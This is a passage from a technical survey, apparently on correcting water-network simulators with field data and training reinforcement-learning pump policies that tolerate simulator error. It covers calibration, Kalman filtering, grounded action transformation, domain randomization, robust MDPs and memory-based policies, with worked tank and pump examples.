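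An operator can often tell which fault is present by looking at hours when the pump is off. In the following table, the pump runs at night and customers draw 500 m³ per hour during the day. All three faults reduce the measured rise at night by the same amount, but their daytime effects differ.

| | Measured rise per hour at night | Measured fall per hour by day |
|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 62.5 cm | 31.3 cm |
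| Pump delivers 900 m³ per hour | 56.3 cm | 31.3 cm |
| Leak of 100 m³ per hour | 56.3 cm | 37.5 cm |
| Gauge shows 90% of any change | 56.3 cm | 28.1 cm |

A flow meter on the pump provides another check. It would read 900 m³ per hour for the worn pump, but about 1,000 for the leak or the faulty gauge. A gauge that always reads 20 cm too high would not trigger this alarm, because it still measures changes in level correctly. In a real network, customers also use water at night, so a leak is harder to distinguish from unexpectedly high demand.

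*HydroJEV* (2026) automates this kind of diagnosis on C-Town, a simulated test network. It examines six hours of SCADA data at a time and tries to distinguish physical faults from cyberattacks and other causes. Its digital twin starts from the reported tank levels 11 hours before the end of each period and replays the reported pump and valve states. A physical fault changes the network itself, so the measurements remain consistent with one another but the twin can't reproduce them. An attacker who stops a pump but reports it as running may instead leave measurements that contradict one another.

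*HydroJEV* uses the same EPANET model for the twin and the supposedly real network, apart from demand variations, measurement noise and the faults added for the test. A utility's model also has errors, and a wrong roughness coefficient, like a fault, would produce consistent measurements that the twin can't reproduce. Replaying the previous year's records can help distinguish model errors from faults. If the mismatch already appears in those records under similar flows, the model was probably wrong all along. If it begins on a particular day, engineers should look for a burst pipe, a closed valve or a failing pump.

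## Correcting the simulator with field data

Once engineers have traced a mismatch to the simulator rather than to a leak or a faulty gauge, they can use the same measurements to correct the simulator. They usually do this by calibration, which means adjusting the simulator's parameters until its output matches the measurements.

Calibration has to work backwards from measured pressures and tank levels to the pipe roughness, demands, valve settings and pump curves behind them, which makes it an *inverse problem*. Most methods use some form of least squares. If $y_i$ is a measurement and $f_i(\theta)$ is the value that the simulator gives for it with parameters $\theta$, the engineer looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

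$$S(\theta) = \sum_i \left(\frac{y_i - f_i(\theta)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of measurement $i$, so precise gauges count for more.

Fitting the simulator to field data is easy when only one value is unknown. Suppose only the worn pump's flow is uncertain, nobody draws water at night, and the tank rises by 55, 57 and 56.75 cm in three separate hours of pumping. The sum of squared differences between the simulated and measured rises is smallest when the simulated rise equals the average, 56.25 cm. In a tank of 1,600 m², that means a flow of 900 m³ per hour. With that value in the simulator, the trained policy would run the pump for 8.9 hours instead of 8.

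### More unknowns than sensors

A whole network has hundreds of unknowns and few gauges. In *Challenges in calibration of water distribution network*, Rathi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) calibrated a model of a 733-pipe zone of the Indian city of Nagpur with pressure readings from two points. *Efficient Numerical Calibration of Water Delivery Network Using Short-Burst Hydrant Trials* (Kołodziej, Cholewa and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 3 to 4 percent of the nodes in urban networks have pressure sensors. Taking readings over more days adds little if the flows are much the same every day.

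Suppose water reaches a gauge through two identical pipes, one after the other, and the simulator gives each a roughness coefficient $C$ of 130 and a head loss of 5 m at peak flow. The gauge shows a total loss of 16.3 m. Both pipes may have aged to a $C$ of 100, so that each loses 8.1 m. Or the first may still have a $C$ of 130, while the second has a $C$ of 84 and loses 11.3 m. The two explanations match the gauge equally well at every flow, but at peak flow they differ by about 3 m in the pressure where the pipes meet, which matters if customers live there.

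Modellers can reduce the number of unknowns by grouping pipes. Rathi and colleagues grouped them by material, diameter and age and gave each group a single roughness coefficient. In the example, the only solution is then a $C$ of 100 for both pipes. Grouping gives wrong coefficients when one pipe differs from the rest of its group in some other way. If the second pipe contains a half-closed valve, the fit spreads the valve's head loss over the whole group.

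Another option is to add prior knowledge to the objective as a penalty for unlikely values:

$$S(\theta) + \sum_j \left(\frac{C_j - C_j^0}{\tau_j}\right)^2.$$

Here $C_j^0$ is the value the engineer expects for pipe $j$, and $\tau_j$ reflects how far off that value might be. If the engineer expects 130 for both pipes and is equally unsure about each, two changes of 30 are penalized less than one change of 46, because $30^2 + 30^2 = 1{,}800$ and $46^2 = 2{,}116$. The fit again gives 100 for both, which is the more plausible answer, though no measurement supports it over the other.

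Inspecting the network is more reliable because it makes unknown values known. Operators in Nagpur control flow by partly closing valves, so Rathi and colleagues obtained each valve's setting from field surveys and operating staff. At least six valves were fully closed, and another was open by only two of its 30 threads.

One of the two methods Kołodziej and colleagues tested estimates the missing pressures instead. A neural network calculates the pressure at every junction from the few measured pressures, and the fit uses all these values. But the network was trained on runs of the same hydraulic model, so its estimates add no new field data. Kołodziej and colleagues warn that the fit may favour the estimates over the real measurements, because the estimates far outnumber the measurements.

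### Tests at high flow

Measuring when flow is high can help more than adding sensors. In the earlier example of a main with a $C$ of 130 in the model and 100 in reality, the simulated pressure was wrong by only 0.3 m at night. If an engineer opens a hydrant and triples the flow in that main, the error grows to 2.4 m, which an ordinary gauge can detect.

A hydrant with a flow meter also helps separate errors in roughness from errors in demand, which can otherwise cancel. Suppose customers really draw 10 litres per second at night but the model uses 13, and $C$ is again 130 instead of 100. Both values are 30 percent too high, so the simulated pressures are right. When the hydrant adds a measured 40 litres per second, the real flow is 50 and the simulated flow is 53, and the model underestimates the head loss by 31 percent.

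Kołodziej and colleagues tried this in a district of a Polish city with about 300 active households. The pipes there carry so little water for their width that roughness hardly affects pressure on an ordinary day. The researchers opened four hydrants at night for three or four minutes each, while 11 temporary sensors recorded the pressure every second. Each hydrant released about 10 m³ per hour, slightly more than the whole district's average peak inflow. The team calibrated the model on three of these trials and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each trial in turn. For comparison, they calibrated it on four periods of ordinary use and tested it on the same hydrant trials.

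The reported reduction in absolute error of up to 45 percent comes from one sensor in one trial, where calibration reduced the error from 3.3 cm to 1.8 cm. Over all the trials, the better of the two algorithms reduced the average error from 10.2 cm to 9.4 cm. Calibrating with hydrant data gave an average error only about 1 mm lower than calibrating with ordinary data, and no lower when the test was an ordinary day. The 1 mm difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't matter in practice to a utility that accepts pressure errors of 1 m.

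The gain was probably small because the pipes are large. Even with a hydrant open, pressure at the sensors fell by less than 1 m, so there was still little head loss from which to estimate roughness. The trials furthest from the reservoir helped most, because they raised the flow in more of the network.

A fire-flow test, which also draws a large flow from a hydrant, can have a much bigger effect if something is blocking a pipe. *The Impact of Hydraulic Model Calibration on Model-Based Leak Localization Accuracy* (2019) describes a real network with pressure sensors at 12 positions. The researchers created artificial leaks of 0.25 to 1 litre per second at four places and checked how accurately different versions of the model could locate them. Correcting the heights of the sensors improved accuracy. Calibration with fire-flow data improved it most and exposed a partly closed valve. An automatic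 fit that adjusted roughness and the losses at fittings and valves together produced the best version.

This is stronger evidence than a smaller pressure error because it shows that the corrected model did better at a task. But the task was finding leaks, and a pumping policy depends on other parts of the model, usually most of all on the mains between the pumps and the tank. Opening a hydrant on a side street may add little flow in those mains. A better test for them is to run two pumps together for an hour under supervision and record the flow, pressure and tank level.

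### A range of plausible simulators

Least squares gives one set of parameters even when many others fit almost as well. *Bayesian calibration* gives a probability distribution over all of them:

$$p(\theta|y) \propto p(y|\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ is how plausible the parameter values $\theta$ are before the engineer sees the measurements $y$. The likelihood $p(y|\theta)$ is the probability of those measurements if $\theta$ were correct.

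Suppose an engineer expects the pump to deliver 1,000 m³ per hour, with a standard deviation of 50. A test with a standard error of 30 then gives 900. If both distributions are normal, combining them gives a mean of 926 and a standard deviation of 26. A schedule that assumes exactly 926 m³ per hour would run the pump for 8.6 hours and leave the tank short in half of the plausible simulators. The utility can avoid this by training the policy on many simulators drawn from the updated distribution.

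For the two pipes, the distribution would include a $C$ of 100 for both, 130 and 84 in either order, and many combinations in between. Simulators drawn from it would give the same pressure at the gauge, but their pressures where the pipes meet could differ by 6 m or more, so the engineer would know to put the next gauge there.

In a real network, no simple formula gives the distribution, so a program has to approximate it by running the simulator many times. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin for Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks* (Mücke, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) speeds this up by replacing the full equations with a neural network. The method estimates the location of a leak, rather than pipe roughness, and the uncertainty in that location. The calculated uncertainty may not cover the neural network's own errors.

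### Errors that no parameter can remove

Both kinds of calibration assume that the simulator would be accurate if its parameters had the right values. Suppose one pump delivers 1,000 m³ per hour and two together deliver 1,800, because they share a narrow main that the simulator leaves out. The simulator gives 1,000 and 2,000, and the only parameter the engineer can adjust multiplies the flow of every pump by the same factor. With equal numbers of measurements for one and two pumps, least squares gives a factor of 0.92. The simulated flows are then 920 and 1,840, so the two-pump flow is more accurate but the one-pump flow, which was correct before, is now wrong. Bayesian calibration doesn't solve this, because more data only narrows the posterior distribution around 0.92.

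The remedy is to add a *discrepancy term* $\delta$:

$$y_i = f(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $x_i$ describes the operating conditions, such as the number of pumps running, and $\epsilon_i$ is the measurement error. In the example, a factor of 1 fits the data exactly if the discrepancy is zero with one pump running and −200 with two.

A factor of 0.9, with a discrepancy of +100 for one pump and zero for two pumps, fits just as well. To choose between the two versions, the engineer needs other information, such as a test of the pump away from the network. Neither version determines the discrepancy for three pumps, which nobody has measured.

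### Updating the simulator continuously

A calibrated simulator becomes less accurate as pumps wear and pipes age. Degeler, Karabulut and colleagues note the same problem in conventional digital twins of critical infrastructure when conditions change. Some utilities therefore recalibrate often. Singapore's water agency, PUB, recalibrates its hydraulic models every day, according to Bentley's *High fidelity digital twin enabled anomaly detection and localization in Singapore*. Since January 2024 this has helped the agency locate two significant underground leaks to within a kilometre. Bentley supplied software for the project, and its account covers leak detection, not pump control.

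An *ensemble Kalman filter* corrects the simulator with each new set of measurements instead of repeating the whole fit. It keeps many copies of the simulator, called an ensemble, with slightly different states and parameters. At each step it runs every copy forward, compares the predictions with the measurements and corrects each copy. Fayaz, Castro-Gama and Alfonso (2024), in *A Multi-step Data Assimilation Framework to Investigate the Effect of Measurement Uncertainty*, give the correction for copy $j$ in a form equivalent to

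$$x_j^{new} = x_j + K\,(z - Mx_j - v_j), \qquad K = PM^T\left(MPM^T + R\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $x_j$ is copy $j$'s prediction, $z$ the measurements, and $M$ a matrix that picks out the quantities the sensors measure. $P$ is the covariance of the predictions across the ensemble, $R$ is the variance of the sensor errors, and $v_j$ is random noise with the same variance. The gain $K$ is large when the copies' predictions differ widely and the sensors are precise.

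Suppose the pump flows in the copies average 1,000 m³ per hour, with a standard deviation of 50. After an hour of pumping from a known starting level, the simulated levels have risen by an average of 62.5 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.1 cm. The sensor, which has a standard error of 2 cm, shows a rise of 56.25 cm. The filter lowers the average simulated level by 4.4 cm. Because copies with a higher flow also have a higher level, the filter also lowers the average flow to 929 m³ per hour. If later readings match the real level exactly, the average flow falls to 908 after the second hour and 901 after the fourth.

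A filter can also correct the level and leave the pump flow unchanged. The digital twin then looks accurate after every update, but still predicts a rise of 62.5 cm for the next hour. That may be good enough for monitoring, because the next reading will correct the level again. It is not enough for training a policy, where the simulator has to run through whole days without new measurements and the error after eight hours would still be 50 cm.

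Much of the work on water networks estimates states in this way. Fayaz and colleagues update pressures, flows and demands. Romero-Ben, Irofti and colleagues (2025) compare two filters that estimate heads and flows on L-TOWN, a benchmark network. *Online state estimation in water distribution systems via Extended Kalman Filtering* (Bartos, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) addresses operators' need for continuous information on pressures and flows. Training a policy requires a filter that also corrects lasting parameters. Work by Todini in 1999, which Fayaz and colleagues identify as the first use of Kalman filters in water networks, calibrated one such parameter, pipe roughness.

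*A Dual EnKF for Estimating Water Level, Bottom Roughness, and Bathymetry* (2016) does this for open channels. It uses one filter for the water level, a second for the roughness of the channel bed and a third for the bed's shape. A single filter would be simpler, but it can become numerically unstable when it adjusts such different kinds of parameters together.

Updating a simulator with noisy sensor readings can make it less accurate than not updating it. Fayaz and colleagues tested their filter on a model of the network in Modena, with 268 nodes and 12 pressure sensors. The filter stopped being useful when the noise in the pressure head exceeded a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 m, or when the noise in the flow measurements exceeded 1 litre per second. In a larger network with 935 nodes and only six pressure sensors, some updates increased the error even at the lowest noise levels. A gauge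 whose elevation is wrong by several metres could do more harm than noise, because its error is the same in every reading and doesn't average out.

Researchers have begun to combine digital twins with reinforcement learning. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses an ensemble Kalman filter alongside a learned supervisory controller. Locatelli, Spadaccino and colleagues built TwinAI, which connects a digital twin of a water network to a learned controller and lets operators test actions in separate branches of the simulation. Their demonstration runs on a live hydraulic simulation, so it can't show how well field data would correct the twin's errors.

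### Learned corrections

Instead of looking for the faulty parameter, engineers can train a *residual model* to predict the simulator's error and add it to each prediction:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + g_\phi(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $f$ is the physics-based simulator and $g_\phi$ is usually a small neural network trained on recorded residuals. For the worn pump, $g_\phi$ would learn to subtract 6.25 cm for each hour of pumping. It can also learn errors that no parameter of $f$ represents, such as the narrow main that limits two pumps. Because $f$ already models most of the dynamics, $g_\phi$ should need less data than a surrogate that has to learn all of them.

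But a residual model can break the physical laws that make the simulator reliable. Subtracting 6.25 cm from the tank level removes 100 m³ of water, while the simulated mains still carry the full 1,000 m³ per hour. This corrects the level but leaves the pressures in the mains wrong, whereas correcting the pump curve would have fixed both.

*Grounded action transformation* leaves the simulator's equations alone and changes the action it receives. As *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) explains, the method trains two neural networks. A forward model $f_{real}$ predicts the next state of the real system from the current state and action. An inverse model $f_{sim}^{-1}$ finds the action that would produce that next state in the simulator. Together they give the transformed action

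$$\hat a_t = f_{sim}^{-1}\left(s_t,\, f_{real}(s_t, a_t)\right).$$

Suppose the policy chooses one hour of pumping. The forward model predicts that the level in the real tank will rise by 56.25 cm, and the inverse model calculates that the simulated pump needs 54 minutes to produce the same rise. The simulator runs the pump for that long, and the policy receives the level that a real hour of pumping would give. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) applies the method to traffic signals. In the earlier traffic example, where queues clear at 1,500 vehicles per hour in reality but 1,800 in the simulator, the method would replace 30 seconds of green with 25 seconds in the simulator.

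The reward must still use the action the policy ordered. The real pump uses electricity for the full hour, so a simulator that charges for only 54 minutes makes pump A look 10 percent cheaper than it is. The policy would then still learn to choose pump A over pump B, even though every simulated tank level was now correct.

The method also needs a simulated action that can produce the right next state. If a leak drains the real tank while the pump is off, no pump action in the simulator can lower the tank by the same amount. Grounding is also harder on the German testbed, which switches pumps on or off for whole minutes. An engineer would have to let the simulated pump run for part of a minute to ground a one-minute action there.

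Random faults cause a different problem, because the basic method predicts a single next state. Suppose a pump in perfect condition fails to start in one hour out of ten. Its average output is the same as the worn pump's, so a forward model that learns the average would turn every hour of pumping the policy orders into 0.9 hours in the simulator. Training would never include an hour in which the pump fails to start, so the policy might not learn to keep a reserve of water for one. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* extends the method to random transitions.

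In *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020) say that the original method needs little real-world data but is not robust when the policy is a complex function, such as a neural network. They replace its two separately trained models with a single action transformation model, which they train end to end with reinforcement learning. They report that neural-network policies transferred successfully in several simulated robot tasks.

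### Where past data runs out

All these corrections are weakest in conditions that the data doesn't cover. Suppose operators have almost always run one pump, and the head loss in the main at that flow is 2 ± 0.3 m. If a new policy doubles the flow, the calibrated simulator predicts a loss of 7.2 ± 1.1 m. The engineer can at least calculate this larger uncertainty, provided that the head-loss formula is right. A neural-network residual model isn't constrained by such a formula and could predict almost any error at the higher flow. An engineer can force its correction to zero outside the data, but the simulator is then uncorrected there.

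Grounded action transformation reduces the problem by collecting data with the policy that is being trained. Engineers run the policy in both the simulator and the real system, fit the transformation, and continue training in the corrected simulator. The new policy may reach states the old one did not, so the engineers may have to repeat the process. For a water utility, each round requires days of supervised operation on the live network with a policy that might be wrong.

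Suppose pump A delivers 1,000 m³ per hour in the simulator and 900 in reality, while pump B delivers 950 in the simulator and 850 in reality. Both use the same power, and each trial measures only the pump the policy chose.

| Training round | Simulated flow of A | Simulated flow of B | Policy chooses | Trial measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 950 | A | 900 |
| 2 | 900 | 950 | B | 850 |
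| 3 | 900 | 850 | A | 900 |

The utility needs two corrections and three rounds of training to reach the right choice, which was also the first one.

Retraining after every correction would be a lot of work, particularly for a twin that changes daily, because engineers would have to check each new policy before using it. They can skip retraining when a correction is too small to change the best action, which they can judge from the earlier tests of one parameter at a time. The utility should still add up the small corrections, since several together could change the best action.

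Repeating the process removes errors that make an action look too good, because the policy tries the action and the trial exposes the error, but it may never expose errors that make an action look too bad. If pump B delivered 950 in reality but 880 in the simulator, the trained policy would choose pump A even after a trial had corrected pump A's simulated flow to 900. Because the policy would never run pump B, the utility would not learn that B was better unless someone tested it deliberately.

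## Training policies that tolerate simulator error

Even after careful calibration, a utility may know only that a pump delivers between 850 and 1,050 m³ per hour. Engineers can pick one value from that range and train the policy as if it were true, or they can train the policy to work across the whole range.

The tank example shows the effect of this choice. The tank starts at 3 m and has to supply 8,000 m³ a day, but this time the operators must decide each evening how many hours the pump will run. At 950 m³ per hour, the middle of the range, 8.4 hours are enough. If the pump really delivers 900, that schedule falls about 420 m³ short, and the tank ends the day 26 cm below its floor. A schedule of 9.4 hours is enough even at 850 m³ per hour, but at 900 it uses 6 percent more electricity than necessary.

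### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains one policy in many versions of the simulator and looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right].$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the uncertain parameters, such as pump flows and pipe roughness, $\nu$ is their distribution, and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with those parameters.

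At the start of each episode, the training program draws new values for $\xi$, which are not part of the policy's input. It runs the policy for the full episode in the simulator with those values, then updates the policy from the rewards. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can perform the update.

The values have to stay fixed during an episode, because a worn pump stays worn all night. If the program drew a new flow every minute, high and low values would largely cancel, and the policy would learn that pump errors hardly matter.

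Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, trained a pump-speed controller in a hydraulic simulation with randomly generated demands, so that it could later work from pressure readings alone, without running the simulation. Random demands prepare a policy for different days, but to protect it against a wrong pump curve, the engineer has to randomize the curve too.

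How cautious the resulting policy is depends on the penalty for a shortage. Suppose each missing cubic metre costs $k$ times as much as the electricity for pumping one at the average flow, and every flow $q$ from 850 to 1,050 is equally likely. Training then looks for the number of hours $h$ that minimises

$$h + \frac{k}{950}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,8000-hq)\right],$$

measured in the cost of an hour's pumping. For $k$ above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

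$$h = \frac{8000}{\sqrt{850^2 + 380{,}000/k}}.$$

| Penalty factor $k$ | Hours of pumping | Share of simulators with a shortage | Level after one day if the true flow is 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 53% | 2.71 m |
| 5 | 9.0 | 22% | 3.04 m |
| 10 | 9.2 | 11% | 3.16 m |
| 100 | 9.4 | 1% | 3.28 m |

With a low penalty, randomized training produces almost the same schedule as training at the average flow, and that schedule fails in the same way at 900 m³ per hour. With a very high penalty, the schedule approaches the worst-case one. If $k$ is below 1, the cheapest policy is to leave the pump off. So a utility that randomizes its simulator but sets the penalty carelessly may get no protection.

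### Choosing the range

Da and colleagues report that heavy randomization can destabilize training. They describe a remedy from robotics called automatic domain randomization, which starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. The ranges it reaches show how much variation the policy can learn to handle, which may be more or less than the real system calls for.

A wide range also makes the policy spend money guarding against conditions that don't exist. With a penalty factor of 10, widening the range to 700–1,200 m³ per hour lengthens the scheduled pumping time from 9.2 to 10.5 hours. If the pump delivers 900 m³ per hour, 8.9 hours is enough.

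The range should therefore come from measurements. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus noise. Their bound on the excess cost contains a term that grows with the variance of the distribution. They recommend spreading the distribution evenly over the parameter values that the measurements cannot rule out. This region shrinks as data accumulate.

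Another option is to fit the distribution directly to operating logs. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses a method that fits the mean and spread of a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters. The paper proves that, with enough data, the distribution converges to the true parameters, provided that no others explain the logs equally well. Logs in which only one pump ever ran contain no information about the flow from two. The method might then return a narrow distribution around a wrong value for the two-pump flow, because it would fit the logs as well as a wide one. The proof also requires that the data's statistics don't change over time, but they do change if a pump wears out while the logs are being collected.

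If the true flow is outside the range, even the most cautious schedule in the table can fail. At 800 m³ per hour, for example, pumping for 9.4 hours leaves the tank almost 30 cm short every day.

The real system can also be inside the range but too rare to influence training. Chen and colleagues show why by proving a bound that grows with the number of simulators. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality, and some policy has a regret of at most $C$ in each, compared with the best policy for that simulator. Its total regret is at most $MC$. The policy with the highest average return has the smallest total regret, so its total is also at most $MC$. Because regret is never negative, this policy's regret in the simulator that matches reality is at most $MC$.

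This guarantee gets weaker as $M$ grows. Suppose an engineer suspects that one of 300 valves is closed and trains on 300 versions of the network, each with a different valve closed. The version that matches reality contributes only 1/300 of the average, so the policy can do badly on it and still have the best average. For parameters with continuous values, Chen and colleagues divide by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. With ten independent parameters, each with a one-in-five chance of being close, that probability is about one in ten million.

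Engineers who don't consider that a valve might be closed are worse off, and randomizing pipe roughness is a poor substitute for randomizing the valve's state. Walski's example suggests that a closed valve may look like a pipe with a $C$ of 15, which loses about 55 times as much head as one with a $C$ of 130 at the same flow. An engineer who considers values from 80 to 140 plausible will never sample one that low.

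### Training for the worst case

Robust training replaces the average with a minimum. The engineer defines an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities, and training looks for

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi,P).$$

For the pump, the return is always lowest at 850 m³ per hour, so the result is the 9.4-hour schedule. This schedule avoids a shortage at every flow in the range, but if the pump really delivers 1,050 m³ per hour, the utility uses 24 percent more electricity than it needs.

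With many decisions in sequence, the standard method solves a *robust Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = \max_a\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\right].$$

$V(s)$ is the return that the best policy can guarantee from state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible distributions of the next state after action $a$. The program starts with arbitrary values for $V$. For each state and action, it finds the distribution that minimizes the bracket. It then picks the action with the best worst case in each state, updates $V$ with the resulting values, and repeats the calculation.

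*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that each round multiplies the largest error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$. Minute-by-minute pumping requires a discount factor of 0.999, so the error is guaranteed to fall tenfold only after about 2,300 rounds. The program can't list every state of a large network, so it may instead run the policy in several simulators and update it on the one with the lowest return. This gives no guarantee about simulators it did not run.

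Averaging over only the worst part of the range is a compromise. The worst tenth of the pump's range is 850 to 870 m³ per hour, so this objective gives between 9.2 and 9.4 hours even if the penalty factor is only 2.

### Why worst-case policies are so cautious

Researchers describe the minimum in the robust Bellman equation as the choice of an imaginary opponent called nature. The equation assumes that nature chooses separately for each state and action. This assumption, called rectangularity, is often physically wrong.

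Suppose a valve divides 1,000 m³ per hour between an east tank and a west tank. The utility knows only that the east tank gets between 40 and 60 percent. The pump runs for five hours before the east side's morning peak and five hours before the west side's evening peak. Each tank needs 2,500 m³ from the pumping before its own peak. If the east tank's share is 40 percent, the east tank gets 2,000 m³ and is 500 m³ short, while the west tank gets 3,000 m³. If the share is 60 percent, the west tank is 500 m³ short instead.

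The worst possible shortage is therefore 500 m³ a day. But under rectangularity, the worst case can combine 40 percent in the morning with 60 percent in the evening, which leaves both tanks 500 m³ short. The policy then pumps more, at extra cost, to prevent a total shortage of 1,000 m³ that no single valve position could cause. In the example with one pump and one tank, the assumption does no harm because the lowest flow is the worst in every state.

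Researchers accept the assumption because without it, as Grand-Clément shows, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that separate choices for every state and action can make policies overly conservative, and lists weaker versions of the assumption. In one, nature chooses separately for each state but not for each action. That would not help with the valve, because morning and evening are different states.

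A more direct remedy is to specify which parameters the states share. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) illustrates this with a Mars rover that communicates through two satellite channels of unknown reliability. The usual method estimates a separate confidence interval for every transition, and it must widen each one to be 95 percent sure that all of them are correct. A model with 100 tank levels and five actions has up to 50,000 transitions, and each interval would be roughly two and a half times as wide as an ordinary 95 percent interval.

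Schnitzer and colleagues keep only the combinations of the two reliabilities that fit all the intervals at once. The resulting problem is hard to solve exactly, so they enlarge the set slightly into a shape that is easier to handle. On standard test problems, their uncertainty estimates were substantially tighter than those from separate intervals. In a water network, the shared parameter could be the roughness of a main, which must fit the head loss at every flow. The guarantee holds only if the equations linking the parameters to the transitions are correct, so it would no longer hold if the simulator left out a valve.

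### When caution is worth its cost

The 2025 paper by Fujinami and colleagues also compares worst-case control with domain randomization and with trusting the best estimate. In all three, the excess cost eventually falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of experiments on the real system. Domain randomization and trusting the estimate achieve the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. The bound for worst-case control is higher, and numerical experiments suggest that worst-case control does use plentiful data less efficiently.

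The order can reverse when there are few experiments. Worst-case control can keep a system stable with only a rough estimate of its parameters, while a controller designed as if the estimate were exact may fail completely. In the experiments, domain randomization fell between the two, although Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that it always does.

This suggests that a utility with a single pump test should train cautiously and narrow the range as it collects more measurements. But the analysis covers linear systems with quadratic costs, which don't include sharp limits like the 3 m floor. It also assumes randomly chosen control inputs, which no utility would use on a live network.

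Fujinami and colleagues define the worst case by regret, which is less cautious than using the cost itself. In the tank example with a penalty factor of 10, their definition gives a pump schedule of 9.2 hours. Running the pump for 9.4 hours would prevent every shortage but cause more regret if the pump turned out to be strong.

### Policies with memory

A fixed schedule of 9.4 hours wastes electricity because it isn't adjusted after the first night, when the pump's actual flow can be measured. If 9.4 hours of pumping deliver 8,470 m³, the flow is 900 m³ per hour, and 8.9 hours are enough from then on. A policy that adjusts in this way would eventually pump for 8.5 hours a day on average across the range, 10 percent less than the worst-case schedule, without any shortage.

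Engineers train such a policy with the same loop as in domain randomization, but also give it its past observations and actions. This usually requires a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Episodes should last several days so that the policy can use what it learns on the first night on later nights.

Grand-Clément gives a simple example of how memory helps a policy. One of two actions leads to a reward, but which one is not known in advance. A policy without memory can guarantee at most half the maximum return, by choosing at random every time, while a policy with memory can choose at random once, observe the result and then always take the right action.

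Standard robust training does not encourage this kind of learning. If it assumes the flow can change freely from state to state, last night's flow doesn't help predict tonight's. Grand-Clément shows that when the uncertainty set is rectangular and convex (any mixture of two possible models is also possible), a policy without memory can be optimal.

A policy can benefit from memory even if it never estimates a parameter explicitly. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider the system

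$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t,$$

where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1 and the controller has to bring $x$ to zero. A controller without memory that sets $u_t = kx_t$ changes the factor from $a$ to $a+k$, which must lie between −1 and 1. For $a = 1.1$, $k$ must be below −0.1, and for $a = -1.1$ it must be above 0.1, so no value works for both. The rule $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous state, does work. Starting from 1, with 0 before it, the size of $x$ goes through 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75 in both systems and continues to shrink.

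Chen and colleagues study an ideal policy with memory, trained on simulators drawn at random from a finite set that includes one matching the real system. Over $H$ steps, its regret grows at most roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound on the average regret per step. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one state and action, the regret grows only with a power of $\log H$. Without memory, the regret per step may never shrink, because the policy can't identify which system it is controlling.

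These results hold only if the policy can get from any state to any other in a limited time, so that no early mistake is permanent. A tank that is too low can refill overnight, but if low pressure lets contaminated water into the pipes, learning from the mistake won't undo the harm. It therefore makes sense to start with the 9.4-hour schedule and shorten it as evidence comes in, rather than starting with 8.4 hours and waiting for a shortage.

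Fujinami and colleagues (2026) prove that a standard training method finds the best linear controller with a given length of memory, provided that the sampled systems are close together and training starts from a controller that already stabilises all of them. They find this starting controller by gradually extending the memory during training. They acknowledge that requiring the systems to be close together may exclude cases in which a suitable controller exists. The guarantee is therefore least likely to apply when the simulators differ greatly, which is when memory would help most.

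### What memory needs from the sensors

The policy can infer the pump's flow only if its sensors are precise enough. Suppose each reading of the tank level has a typical error of 2 cm. The difference between two readings then has a typical error of 2.8 cm, or 45 m³ of water. After one minute of pumping, the estimated flow is uncertain by 2,700 m³ per hour, which makes it useless. The uncertainty falls to about 45 m³ per hour after one hour, which is still almost half the distance from the middle of the range to either end, and to about 6 m³ per hour after eight hours.

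The training simulator must include these sensor errors. A policy trained only on exact levels could learn to infer the flow from the first minute of readings, and might then overreact to sensor noise in the real tank.

The policy also needs the right measurements. Without a flow meter on the pump, it may respond to a faulty level gauge as if the pump were weak, and run the pump for too long. In the German testbed, the state contains the current tank level but no earlier ones, so a policy without its own memory can't calculate how fast the tank is filling.

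Even a policy that reads the level every minute needs memory to find out which of two pumps uses less electricity, because it has to compare consumption on different nights.

The parameters may also change after the policy has inferred them. If the pump's flow stays constant in every training episode, the policy may learn to ignore new evidence after the first few days. It would then not adapt to a sudden failure, so some episodes should include a pump that weakens or stops partway through.

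### Penalizing actions that the data do not support

Pessimistic methods keep a single simulator but reduce the reward wherever its predictions are uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - u(s,a).$$

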